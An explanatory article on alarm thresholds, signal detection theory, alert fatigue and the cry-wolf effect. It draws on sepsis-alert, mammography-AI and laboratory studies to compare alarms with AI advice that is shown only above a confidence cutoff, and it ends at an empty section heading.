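# Alarm thresholds, alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect as precedents for gated AI advice

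## Why alarms and withheld AI advice pose a similar problem

An alarm threshold is the signal level above which a warning system sounds. Smoke detectors, cockpit collision warnings and hospital monitors all have one. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one misses some real emergencies. The threshold also affects how people respond, because after enough alarms, or enough false ones, many respond slowly or stop responding. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this since the 1980s. Developers of AI advice now make a similar choice when they set a cutoff, the confidence level below which the system withholds its recommendation and a person decides alone.

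The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, made by the US health-records company Epic Systems, is a typical alarm. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs stop working properly, and early treatment lowers the risk of death. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizations with 731 hospitals were using the model by August 2025.

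Vara MG, a German program that helps radiologists read breast X-rays, shows an assessment only when its confidence is high. Its models score how suspicious each woman's images look. If the score is low enough, the program tags the examination "normal". A very high score triggers an alert that marks the suspicious area, but only if the radiologist has already judged the images unsuspicious. The program shows no assessment for scores in between. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at 12 German screening sites.

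### The four outcomes

An alarm has four possible outcomes: a hit (event, alarm), a miss (event, no alarm), a false alarm (no event, alarm) and a correct silence (no event, no alarm). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, using a threshold of 25, the level Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

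| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 25 | 650 hits | about 3,830 false alarms | about 4,480 |
| Score stays below 25 | 399 misses | about 27,070 correct silences | about 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The sepsis column comes from Tuttle and colleagues. The split of the other column is calculated from their specificity of 87.6%, the share of hospitalizations without sepsis in which the alarm stayed silent. Each hospitalization counts once, however many times the score crossed the threshold, and it counts as a hit only if the score crossed the threshold in the eight hours before sepsis set in.

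Four quantities follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of real events for which the alarm fires: 650 of 1,049, or 62%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the alarm fires: about 3,830 of 30,902, or 12.4%.
- Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true: 650 of about 4,480, or 14.5%.
- The base rate is how common the event is among the cases watched: 1,049 of 31,951, or 3.3%.

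Engineers usually judge a detector by its sensitivity and false alarm rate. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, matters more to the person at the bedside, who must decide whether to believe an alert. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators get a sense of an alarm's precision from experience, but not of its sensitivity or false alarm rate. If so, staff may distrust an alarm that its designers consider good, and both may be right because they judge it by different measures.

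### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

The Epic model is five times as likely to fire for a patient who is about to develop sepsis as for one who is not (62% against 12.4%). Even so, about six of every seven alerts in the table are false, because hospitalizations without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than 29 to 1 in the column totals. At that ratio, 12.4% of the larger group is far more patients than 62% of the smaller one.

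Suppose instead that half of the 31,951 patients had developed sepsis and the model had performed exactly as well. It would have produced about 9,900 hits and 1,980 false alarms, a precision of 83%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *s·b* / (*s·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

Even if the model caught all 1,049 sepsis cases with the same number of false alarms, only 21% of its alerts would be true. For half of the alerts to be true at the current sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 12.4% to about 2%.

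Differences between real hospitals also show this effect. Wong and colleagues tested the same model at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each to give 60% sensitivity. The false alarm rate was 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But precision was lower at MetroHealth, at 20% compared with 26%, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analysed there and 6.4% in Oregon.

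Silences look far more accurate than alerts partly because most patients never develop sepsis. In the Boston data, 98.5% of silences were correct, but 96.7% of the patients never developed sepsis, so an alarm that never sounded would have been correct 96.7% of the time.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested a cockpit display that warned student pilots of approaching aircraft. At a neutral threshold, the display detected 36 of 46 dangerous approaches and gave 10 false alarms in 34 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it detected 42 and gave 16 false alarms, or one additional false alarm for each additional detection. That trade-off was good because danger was common in the test, where more than half of the aircraft came too close. If dangerous approaches were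 as rare as sepsis in Boston, each additional detection would bring about 40 additional false alarms.

Designers tend to accept frequent false alarms because they regard a miss as the more harmful error. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes to it the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. Signal detection theory supplies a formula for the best threshold, given the base rate and the harm from each type of error. The formula is hard to apply because the harm from a false alarm includes its effect on how people treat the next alarm.

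### Alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts as the alerts become more numerous, repetitive or useless. The cry-wolf effect is the narrower case in which people respond to an alarm more slowly or less often because earlier alarms were false. Writers on hospital alarms often treat the two as the same. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described fatigue only loosely or did not define it.

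Alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect have different causes. Michels and colleagues note that too many alarms can cause fatigue, whether the alarms are true or false, but they describe "crying wolf" as distrust that builds up through frequent false alarms. Nurses on a ward where every alarm was genuine could still tire of the alarms, though they would have no reason to disbelieve them.

Volume and repetition seem to matter in practice. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received on-screen reminders about care such as vaccines and screening tests. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept any of them fell by 30%. It fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier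 one for the same patient. A reminder that a vaccine is due can be accurate every time it appears, so false alerts are an unlikely explanation. However, Ancker and colleagues used repetition as a proxy for uninformative alerts, and some of the decline may have occurred because clinicians learned that the reminders were seldom worth reading. They found no steady fall in acceptance after a new reminder was introduced, which is evidence against the idea that exposure over time is enough to dull the response.

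People can also distrust alerts without being fatigued by them. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the record system's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, and gave this as the reason for feeling no fatigue.

The distinction between the volume of alerts and their credibility matters when choosing a remedy. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it has fired. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. Muting therefore does little to make alerts more credible. Raising the threshold normally reduces their number and makes them more credible, because the alerts it removes are disproportionately false. When responses improve after a hospital raises a threshold, it is hard to tell whether the lower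 volume or the greater credibility was responsible.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people respond to an alarm system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means doing what an alarm indicates when it fires, as when a doctor orders blood cultures because of a sepsis alert. Reliance means taking the alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as when a nurse skips an extra check because no alert has appeared.

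According to Wickens and Colcombe, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. These effects are not entirely separate, however. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* that the precision of alerts affected both compliance and reliance, while the accuracy of silences did not affect compliance.

More of either is not always better. At the precision in the Boston table, a clinician who treated every flagged patient would treat about six without sepsis for each one with it. A clinician who relied heavily on a model with 62% sensitivity would leave many cases to chance, because the model misses 38% of them. Reliance is also harder to observe, because hospital software logs the alerts that staff dismiss but not the checks they don't make.

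### Gated AI advice

AI advice is gated when people see a recommendation only if it passes a cutoff. Computer scientists usually call this selective prediction or deferral. Coverage is the share of cases in which the advice appears. In the German mammography programme, 56.7% of examinations qualified for the "normal" tag and 1.5% for the high-suspicion alert, so combined coverage was about 58%.

A system can withhold its advice openly or without comment. The mammography software leaves an examination untagged. In an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians instead read that "the model defers to you". *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested several wordings of such messages on people looking for animals in wildlife-camera photographs.

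Comparing gated advice with an alarm requires defining the event to be detected. For a sepsis alarm, the event is sepsis. For gated advice, the natural choice is to treat a correct AI recommendation as the event and the AI's confidence as the score. The other terms then follow from these choices.

| Alarm | Gated AI advice |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Cutoff |
| Share of cases in which the alarm fires | Coverage |
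| Hit | Correct advice shown |
| Miss | Correct advice withheld |
| False alarm | Wrong advice shown |
| Correct silence | Wrong advice withheld |
| Sensitivity | Share of the AI's correct advice that people see |
| False alarm rate | Share of the AI's wrong advice that people see |
| Precision | Share of the advice shown that is correct |
| Base rate | Share of all the AI's advice, shown or withheld, that is correct |
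| Compliance | Following advice when it appears |
| Reliance | Treating the absence of advice as a sign about the case |
| Alert fatigue | Paying less attention to advice as its volume grows |
| Cry-wolf effect | Discounting advice because earlier advice was wrong |

A low cutoff for showing AI advice lets people see advice in more cases, but more of it will be wrong, which may teach them to discount the rest. Raising the cutoff protects the credibility of the advice they still see, but withholds some that would have helped. The comparison with alarms is imperfect, most obviously because a silent alarm normally means that all is well, whereas people don't know what the AI would have recommended when its advice is withheld.

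### What different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments give the strongest evidence about cause and effect, because the researcher decides how often the alarm is true and can compare otherwise identical groups. But they are less realistic. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment tested 56 students who earned €7 plus a bonus of up to €8, and laboratory events are often far more common than real emergencies.

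Hospital records show how professionals respond to very large numbers of real alerts. These records can be hard to interpret because, as Ancker and colleagues point out, clinicians often have good reason to override an alert. Accident investigations can reconstruct in detail how an ignored or missing alarm contributed to a disaster. But investigators study cases that ended badly, so their reports cannot establish how often people ignore alarms without harm.

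Validation studies measure a model's sensitivity and precision at a given threshold by comparing its alerts with what later happened to the patients. They may not show how people respond to the alerts. In the Boston study, no clinician saw the model's scores. Wong and colleagues studied live alerts but did not design their study to measure effects on deaths. Randomized trials can measure such effects, but a trial that compares an alert with no alert tests the model, its threshold and the staff's response together. If patients fare no better, it may be unclear which part failed.

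The most direct evidence on AI cutoffs comes from studies in which people make decisions with full advice, filtered advice or none. Jabbour and colleagues compared all three among 259 clinicians. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and deliberately included some correct ones (about 11% of those withheld). This design isolates how clinicians react when advice is missing, but it cannot settle where to put a cutoff in a working system, which must withhold advice based only on the model's confidence.

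## How signal detection theory sets an alarm threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to decide whether an event is present when the evidence is ambiguous. Engineers developed it in the 1940s and 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and medical researchers later adopted it. The theory separates an alarm's ability to distinguish events from non-events from its threshold, which is the amount of evidence required before it sounds.

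### Two overlapping distributions

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain signal detection theory with the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In their illustrative figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 therefore indicates a healthy eye and 45 a diseased one, but 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will diagnose some healthy patients and miss some sick ones. Any other threshold between 10 and 40 also produces both errors.

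The standard model replaces these ranges with two bell curves of equal width, one for the scores of non-events and one for the scores of events. Scores are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the scores in each group spread. The non-event curve is centred at 0 and the event curve at *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), so *d′* is the distance between the average non-event and the average event. The threshold *c* is on the same scale, so at *c* = 1 the alarm fires for scores more than one standard deviation above the average non-event. Some researchers measure *c* from the midpoint between the curves instead, which lowers every value of *c* by half of *d′*.

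Sensitivity is the share of the event curve that lies above *c*, and the false alarm rate is the share of the non-event curve that lies above it. If Φ(*x*) stands for the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then:

sensitivity = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*c*)

Both formulas also work in reverse, giving *d′* and *c* from an alarm's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The Epic sepsis model in the Boston hospitals had a sensitivity of 62% and a false alarm rate of 12.4%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 1.2.

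### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Lowering *c* puts a larger part of both curves above the threshold, so hits and false alarms rise together. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. Suppose doctors order further tests for every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, and that this catches 80 of every 100 cancers while sending 20 of every 100 healthy women for tests. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers but send 50 healthy women for tests. *d′* is almost the same at both settings (1.68 and 1.64), so doctors catch the 15 additional cancers because the threshold is lower, not because they are better at telling which women have cancer.

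Researchers often plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing *c* moves an alarm along its curve, while a larger *d′* raises the whole curve, so the alarm can catch more events at the same false alarm rate.

Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists judged whether abnormalities on breast X-rays were malignant. The radiologists first read the images in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of visual features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, these aids raised their sensitivity from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept sensitivity at 67% and reduced the false alarm rate from 20% to 8%. Without the aids, they could have changed their threshold to reduce either missed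 cancers or false alarms, but only by increasing the other.

A sensitivity target alone is therefore a weak test of an alarm's quality. Swets and colleagues wrote in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity but set no limit on false alarms. A manufacturer with a poor detector can meet that specification by lowering the threshold.

### The rule for the best threshold

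Let *M* be how much more harm a miss does than a hit, and let *W* be how much more harm a false alarm does than a correct silence. Let *p* be the probability that a case with a given score is an event.

1. If the alarm fires, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)·*W*, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*. If it stays silent, the expected harm is *p*·*M*.

2. Firing is better when *p*·*M* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*W*. Rearranging gives the rule in its probability form: alert when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

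3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, links *p* to the score. With base rate *b*, *p* / (1 − *p*) = *L* × *b* / (1 − *b*). Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, the height of the event curve at that score divided by the height of the non-event curve.

4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives the rule in its likelihood-ratio form: alert when *L* > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*W* / *M*].

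5. For two bell curves of equal width, *L* always rises with the score, so one threshold separates the scores that warrant an alarm from those that don't. If *β* is the value on the right-hand side of step 4, the best threshold is *c* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Swets and colleagues credit the likelihood-ratio form to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The probability form is easier to use when a model produces trustworthy probabilities, because those probabilities already account for the base rate. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, alerting is worthwhile at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%.

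If an alarm with *d′* = 2 watches for an event with a base rate of 2%, and a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, then *β* is 49 × 1/10 = 4.9 and the best threshold is *c* = 1.79. In 10,000 cases, the alarm would catch 116 of the 200 events and give 356 false alarms. This threshold is the best one even though only about a quarter of the alarms would be true. The weakest case that sets off the alarm has a 9% probability of being an event, but precision, the share of alarms that are true, is higher because it averages over all the alarms, including much stronger ones. A designer who insisted that at least half of all alarms be true would set this threshold too high.

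A rough estimate of the two harms can be good enough. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, the total harm in this example is 1,194 units at the best threshold. If we instead estimated that a miss was about 6.6 times as harmful as a false alarm, we would set the threshold at *c* = 2, where the total is 1,223 units, only 2% more. Larger errors add more harm, with totals of 1,872 units at *c* = 1 and 1,696 at *c* = 3.

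Swets and colleagues point out that every threshold also implies a judgement about the relative harm of misses and false alarms, even if no one made it deliberately. Under the equal-width model, the threshold of 25 in the Boston sepsis data would be best if a miss did about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm, a ratio that doctors can dispute once it is stated.

A fixed threshold is unlikely to suit every setting. Swets and colleagues examined HIV blood tests. The manufacturers had chosen thresholds for screening donated blood and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Discarding a pint of good blood does much less harm than pursuing further tests on an uninfected person. Estimated infection rates also differed greatly between the groups tested, from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics.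 If the harms stayed the same, the best likelihood ratio for the threshold would fall from about 3,000 in the first group to near 1 in the second.

### The person as a second detector

People who respond to alarms have thresholds of their own. In a US Air Force study from the 1970s that Swets and colleagues describe, 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy varied between air bases, but the wide range of false alarm rates also suggests that nobody had controlled how much evidence a technician needed before reporting a crack.

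Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, extended signal detection theory to a person working with an alarm. They treated the alarm and the person as two detectors with noisy, partly overlapping inputs. Once the alarm sounds, the person can look at the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Performance depends on both detectors and on how the person combines them.

In this model, a person should need less evidence to act after an alarm than after a silence. Researchers call the required amount of evidence a criterion, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) traces the idea of two criteria to Robinson and Sorkin in 1985. The rule from the previous section gives both criteria once the base rate is replaced. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) replaces it with the alarm's precision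 after an alarm and with the probability of an event given silence after a silence.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through a case in which the person and the alarm each have a *d′* of 1, half of all cases are events, and a miss does twice the harm of a false alarm. On a scale where the evidence from non-events averages 0, the alarm's threshold is 0.2. A person working without the alarm should act on any evidence above −0.19. If the alarm sounds, the person's threshold should fall to −0.82, so they act unless their other evidence points clearly to a non-event. If the alarm does not sound, their threshold should rise to 0.81.

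*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) uses these shifts to measure compliance and reliance. Compliance is how far a person's criterion drops after an alarm, and reliance is how far it rises when the system stays silent, both compared with having no alarm system. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the ideal compliance is 0.63 and the ideal reliance is 1.01.

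Even ideal use of an alarm may add little. When person and alarm each have a *d′* of 1, the best combined *d′* is about 1.3. Adding an alarm with a *d′* of 0.5 to the same person raises it only to about 1.08. If the alarm has a *d′* of 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person contributes almost nothing. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximation for the best that a person (*H*) and an alarm (*A*) can achieve together:

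combined *d′* ≈ √(*d′*ₕ² + *d′*ₐ² − 0.3·*d′*ₕ·*d′*ₐ)

where the subscripts h and a stand for the person and the alarm. Part of the information is lost because the alarm reports only yes or no. If the person could see the full score, the last term would disappear, and two detectors with a *d′* of 1 would reach 1.41. The formula also assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors. A nurse and a sepsis model that both look at the same blood pressure reading will often go wrong together, and the gain will be smaller.

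Users tend to fall short of the ideal. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed experiments in which people gave too little weight to good alarms and too much to worthless ones. In the study by Wiczorek and colleagues, 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3 with the help of a red or green cue. When the cue had a *d′* of 1.93, the students reached only 1.46 in their last block of aided trials, little better than the 1.41 they had just reached without it. Meyer and Kuchar's formula suggests they could have reached at most about 2.2, and they would have done better even by ignoring the images and following the cue.

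### Why the best threshold for the alarm may not be best for the pair

According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually chose the threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Their analysis showed that this threshold would not give the best results once a person was involved. Overall performance was highly sensitive to how the person monitored the system, and they argued for adjusting the alarm to the person's workload.

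The rule for a solitary alarm assumes that every false alarm triggers a full response and that nobody else will notice events the alarm misses. Neither assumption holds when a competent person is also watching. If staff can dismiss false alarms at a glance, *W* is smaller and the threshold should be lower. The threshold should be higher if they would notice most of the missed events anyway, because that makes *M* smaller. The threshold also changes how staff respond, through the cry-wolf effect, so a designer has to work out the alarm's threshold and the person's criteria together.

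The theory alone does not determine whether to raise or lower the threshold. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an alarm can outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent. But in Wickens and Colcombe's own cockpit experiments, student pilots with the lower-threshold alarm judged conflicts more accurately and did better at a simulated flying task, even though they complied less readily with its alerts. One likely reason is that an alarm with few misses lets pilots take their eyes off the traffic display.

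The model also normally treats a person's *d′* as fixed, whether or not an alarm has sounded. But Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto that suggested people may distinguish events from non-events differently after an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully. If so, an alarm would help by directing attention, a benefit that the combined *d′* formula leaves out.

### A worked example

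With the same alarm (*d′* = 2) and base rate (2%) as before, 10,000 cases include 200 events. The table compares five thresholds under different assumptions about how staff respond.

| Threshold *c* | Sensitivity | Alarms per 10,000 cases | Precision | Events acted on: response matches precision | Events acted on: same, after a quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1,723 | 10% | 8% | 37% |
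| 1.5 | 69% | 793 | 17% | 12% | 41% |
| 2 | 50% | 323 | 31% | 15% | 36% |
| 2.25 | 40% | 200 | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 16% | 45 | 71% | 11% | 14% |

If staff respond to every alarm, the share of events they act on equals the alarm's sensitivity. That share is highest at the lowest threshold in the table, where staff act on 84% of events but also respond to 1,555 false alarms.

Suppose that staff respond to a share of alarms equal to the alarm's precision, as people roughly do in some laboratory experiments. If 10% of alarms are true, they respond to 10% of alarms. Suppose also that they cannot tell true alarms from false ones, so they respond to both at the same rate. The share of events they act on is then the alarm's sensitivity multiplied by its precision.

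Under these assumptions, the lowest of the five thresholds is the worst. Staff would act on about 8% of events at *c* = 1, 15% at *c* = 2 and 11% at *c* = 3, with a peak of about 16% near *c* = 2.25. Lowering the threshold from there to *c* = 1 roughly doubles sensitivity, from 40% to 84%, but cuts precision to a quarter of its value. At *c* = 1, staff would respond 168 times in 10,000 cases, and about 152 of those responses would be to false alarms.

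Staff who matched their response rate to the alarms' precision would cause more harm than necessary. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, responding is worthwhile whenever an alarm has more than a 9% chance of being true. Alarms at *c* = 1 have a precision of 9.8%, so staff with no other information should respond to all of them. A threshold of 2.25 is the best a designer can choose for staff who match their responses to precision, but training that persuaded them to respond more often would help far more than moving the threshold.

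The threshold at which staff act on the most events also depends on how strongly they discount false alarms. If they respond to a share of alarms equal to the square root of precision, they respond to 32% of alarms when 10% are true. The best threshold then falls to about *c* = 1.65, where they act on 29% of events. The best threshold also falls when events are more common. At a base rate of 20%, with the response rate again equal to precision, it is near *c* = 1.4, and staff act on half of all events. With a better detector (*d′* = 3) and the original base rate of 2%, staff would act on 49% of events at the best threshold, three times as many as with *d′* = 2.

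### How cheap checking changes the result

The assumption that staff cannot tell true alarms from false ones is often too pessimistic, since a nurse can look at the patient and a pilot can look out of the window. The last column of the table shows the results if staff quickly check every alarm and the check confirms 90% of true alarms and only 10% of false ones. Staff are then assumed to respond to a share of the confirmed alarms equal to the precision of those alarms (the share that are true).

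At *c* = 1, the check raises precision from 10% to 49% and the share of events acted on from 8% to 37%. That share now peaks at a threshold of about 1.5, where it reaches 41%, compared with 16% at 2.25 without the check. If staff responded to every confirmed alarm, the lowest threshold would again catch the most events, with 76% acted on at *c* = 1.

Checking also changes the threshold that minimises harm. Suppose, as before, that a miss is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary response, and that each check does a tenth of the harm of an unnecessary response, mainly in lost time. If staff check every alarm and respond to every confirmed one, alerting reduces expected harm once the probability of a real problem reaches about 2.2%, compared with 9% without checking. The best threshold falls from 1.79 to 1.05. The number of alarms more than triples, from 472 to 1,605 per 10,000 cases, but total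 harm is about a fifth lower than if the designer had kept the threshold at 1.79.

Doctors also distinguish evidence that justifies a test from evidence that justifies treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. An alarm that prompts only a quick look can use a threshold near the lower probability, but one that prompts staff to start a risky treatment at once needs a threshold near the higher one.

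Staff may not have time to check every alarm, even when each check is quick. Suppose they can check only 323 alarms per 10,000 cases, pick them at random, and act on every alarm that the check confirms. At *c* = 1 they would check fewer than a fifth of the alarms and act on 14% of events. At *c* = 2 they could check every alarm and would act on 45%. At *c* = 3 they would have time to spare but would act on only 14%, because the alarm would miss the other 86%. The best threshold under these conditions is the one that gives staff just enough time to check every alarm. If the alarm also showed its score, staff could check the 323 highest-scoring cases first and would do as well at *c* = 1 as at *c* = 2.

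## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed events

If people respond to only 10% of alarms when 10% are true, lowering the alarm threshold can reduce the number of real events they act on. Laboratory experiments show how closely people's behaviour fits this assumption and what changes that behaviour. Researchers can also vary false alarms and misses separately in these experiments, whereas moving a threshold changes both.

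### Probability matching

Researchers often trace the cry-wolf effect to Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book about fear and the credibility of warnings. Breznitz examined how the effect of a false alarm depends on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and people's chances of protecting themselves. One chapter covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

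Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with sounds taken from civilian cockpit alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate close to the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on 138 students and the same three levels of reliability, found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

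Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, matching is still right 62.5% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 75%. These figures treat ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one as equally bad. If missed events are serious enough, they can justify responding to every alarm, as in the earlier worked example.

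People can also respond to modest differences in precision. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn on the decision to salt roads before a cold night. Some participants received advice from a decision aid that recommended salting whenever the probability of freezing passed a threshold. In one condition the aid recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of these were false alarms (64%). In another it recommended salting 56 times, and 38 were false alarms (68%). The 11 additional recommendations therefore included nine false alarms and two correct ones. Participants in the second condition trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it, an effect LeClerc and Joslyn described as moderate.

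### Alarms that people cannot check

The first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues shows that average response rates can hide large differences between people. In it, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while containers of finished product passed a control station, about six a minute. A red light marked a container as faulty, and a green light marked it as sound. The students could rework a container or let it through, but could not check whether the light was right.

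The alarm had a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% in every group. The researchers varied its precision across groups by setting the share of faulty containers between 5% and 81%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of red lights were correct. Students learned the alarm's accuracy from 100 practice trials with feedback, then saw a table of its actual hits, misses and false alarms. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

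By the second block of 100 containers, students responded to about 16% of red lights when 10% were true, and to nearly all when 70% or 90% were true. Differences between the groups accounted for about half of the variation in response rates (a partial eta squared of 0.54). Few students responded at their group's average rate, although the averages at the three lower levels of precision looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half of the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them and three responded to nearly all. The other 16 responded to some, usually a larger share than were true. When half of the alarms were true, for instance, these students responded to 66%.

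All-or-none responding was therefore much more common than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues (35 of 56 students, compared with about 10%). Some of this difference may be due to whether participants could check the alarm against other evidence. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss of his own experiments, in which at most 12% of participants responded all-or-none when they could check the alarm, but up to 52% when they could not.

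The cry-wolf effect in the plant experiment was partly a reasonable response to the incentives, which may differ in a real plant. Both errors carried equal penalties, so a student whose alarms were true less than half of the time earned the most points by ignoring them all. Ignoring alarms also freed time for the arithmetic, and students in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed more orders than the others.

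### How checking and workload change the response

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 students access to alarm validity information, which is independent evidence of whether an alarm is true. The students could open a menu and view a heat image of the container, which always showed the right answer. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the arithmetic.

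The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were true, no student ignored nearly all the alarms, and only two of the 32 students ignored more than half in the second block. The researchers had expected students to check most often when an alarm was equally likely to be true or false, and to skip checks when they could be fairly sure either way. Instead, students in the 10% group checked almost every alarm, though nine checks in ten found nothing wrong.

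Students were less careful when most alarms were true. When 90% were true, the most common response was to rework the container without checking, which carried a 10% chance of being wrong. Students accepted that risk but avoided the equal risk of ignoring an alarm that was only 10% likely to be true, even though the penalties were the same. As a result, they made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but on only 82% when 70% were true.

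Because of this checking, students in the three groups with the lowest precision completed fewer supply orders, about 61 compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, with 60 new students, a check required two readings and took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment restored the shorter check and added a third task, in which another 60 students opened and closed valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. The added task changed behaviour far more than the slower check had. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%.

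The table gives the most common response in each experiment.

| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and a third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Mixed | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Respond | Check | Check | Respond |
| 90% | Respond | Respond | Respond | Respond |

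These results limit where the earlier worked example applies. It assumed that staff respond to a share of alarms equal to the alarms' precision, which fits the average student who could not check alarms but badly underestimates how often people respond when they can check easily and have time to do so. Competing work seems to affect responses more than the length of each check does, although the third and fourth experiments changed these two factors by amounts that are hard to compare.

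A few misses could also make people check much more often. In the second experiment, when the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, students went from checking almost none of them to checking about 40%. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same change raised checking to only about 9%. Busier people therefore relied more on the absence of an alarm, which leaves them more exposed to missed events.

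### Separating false alarms from misses

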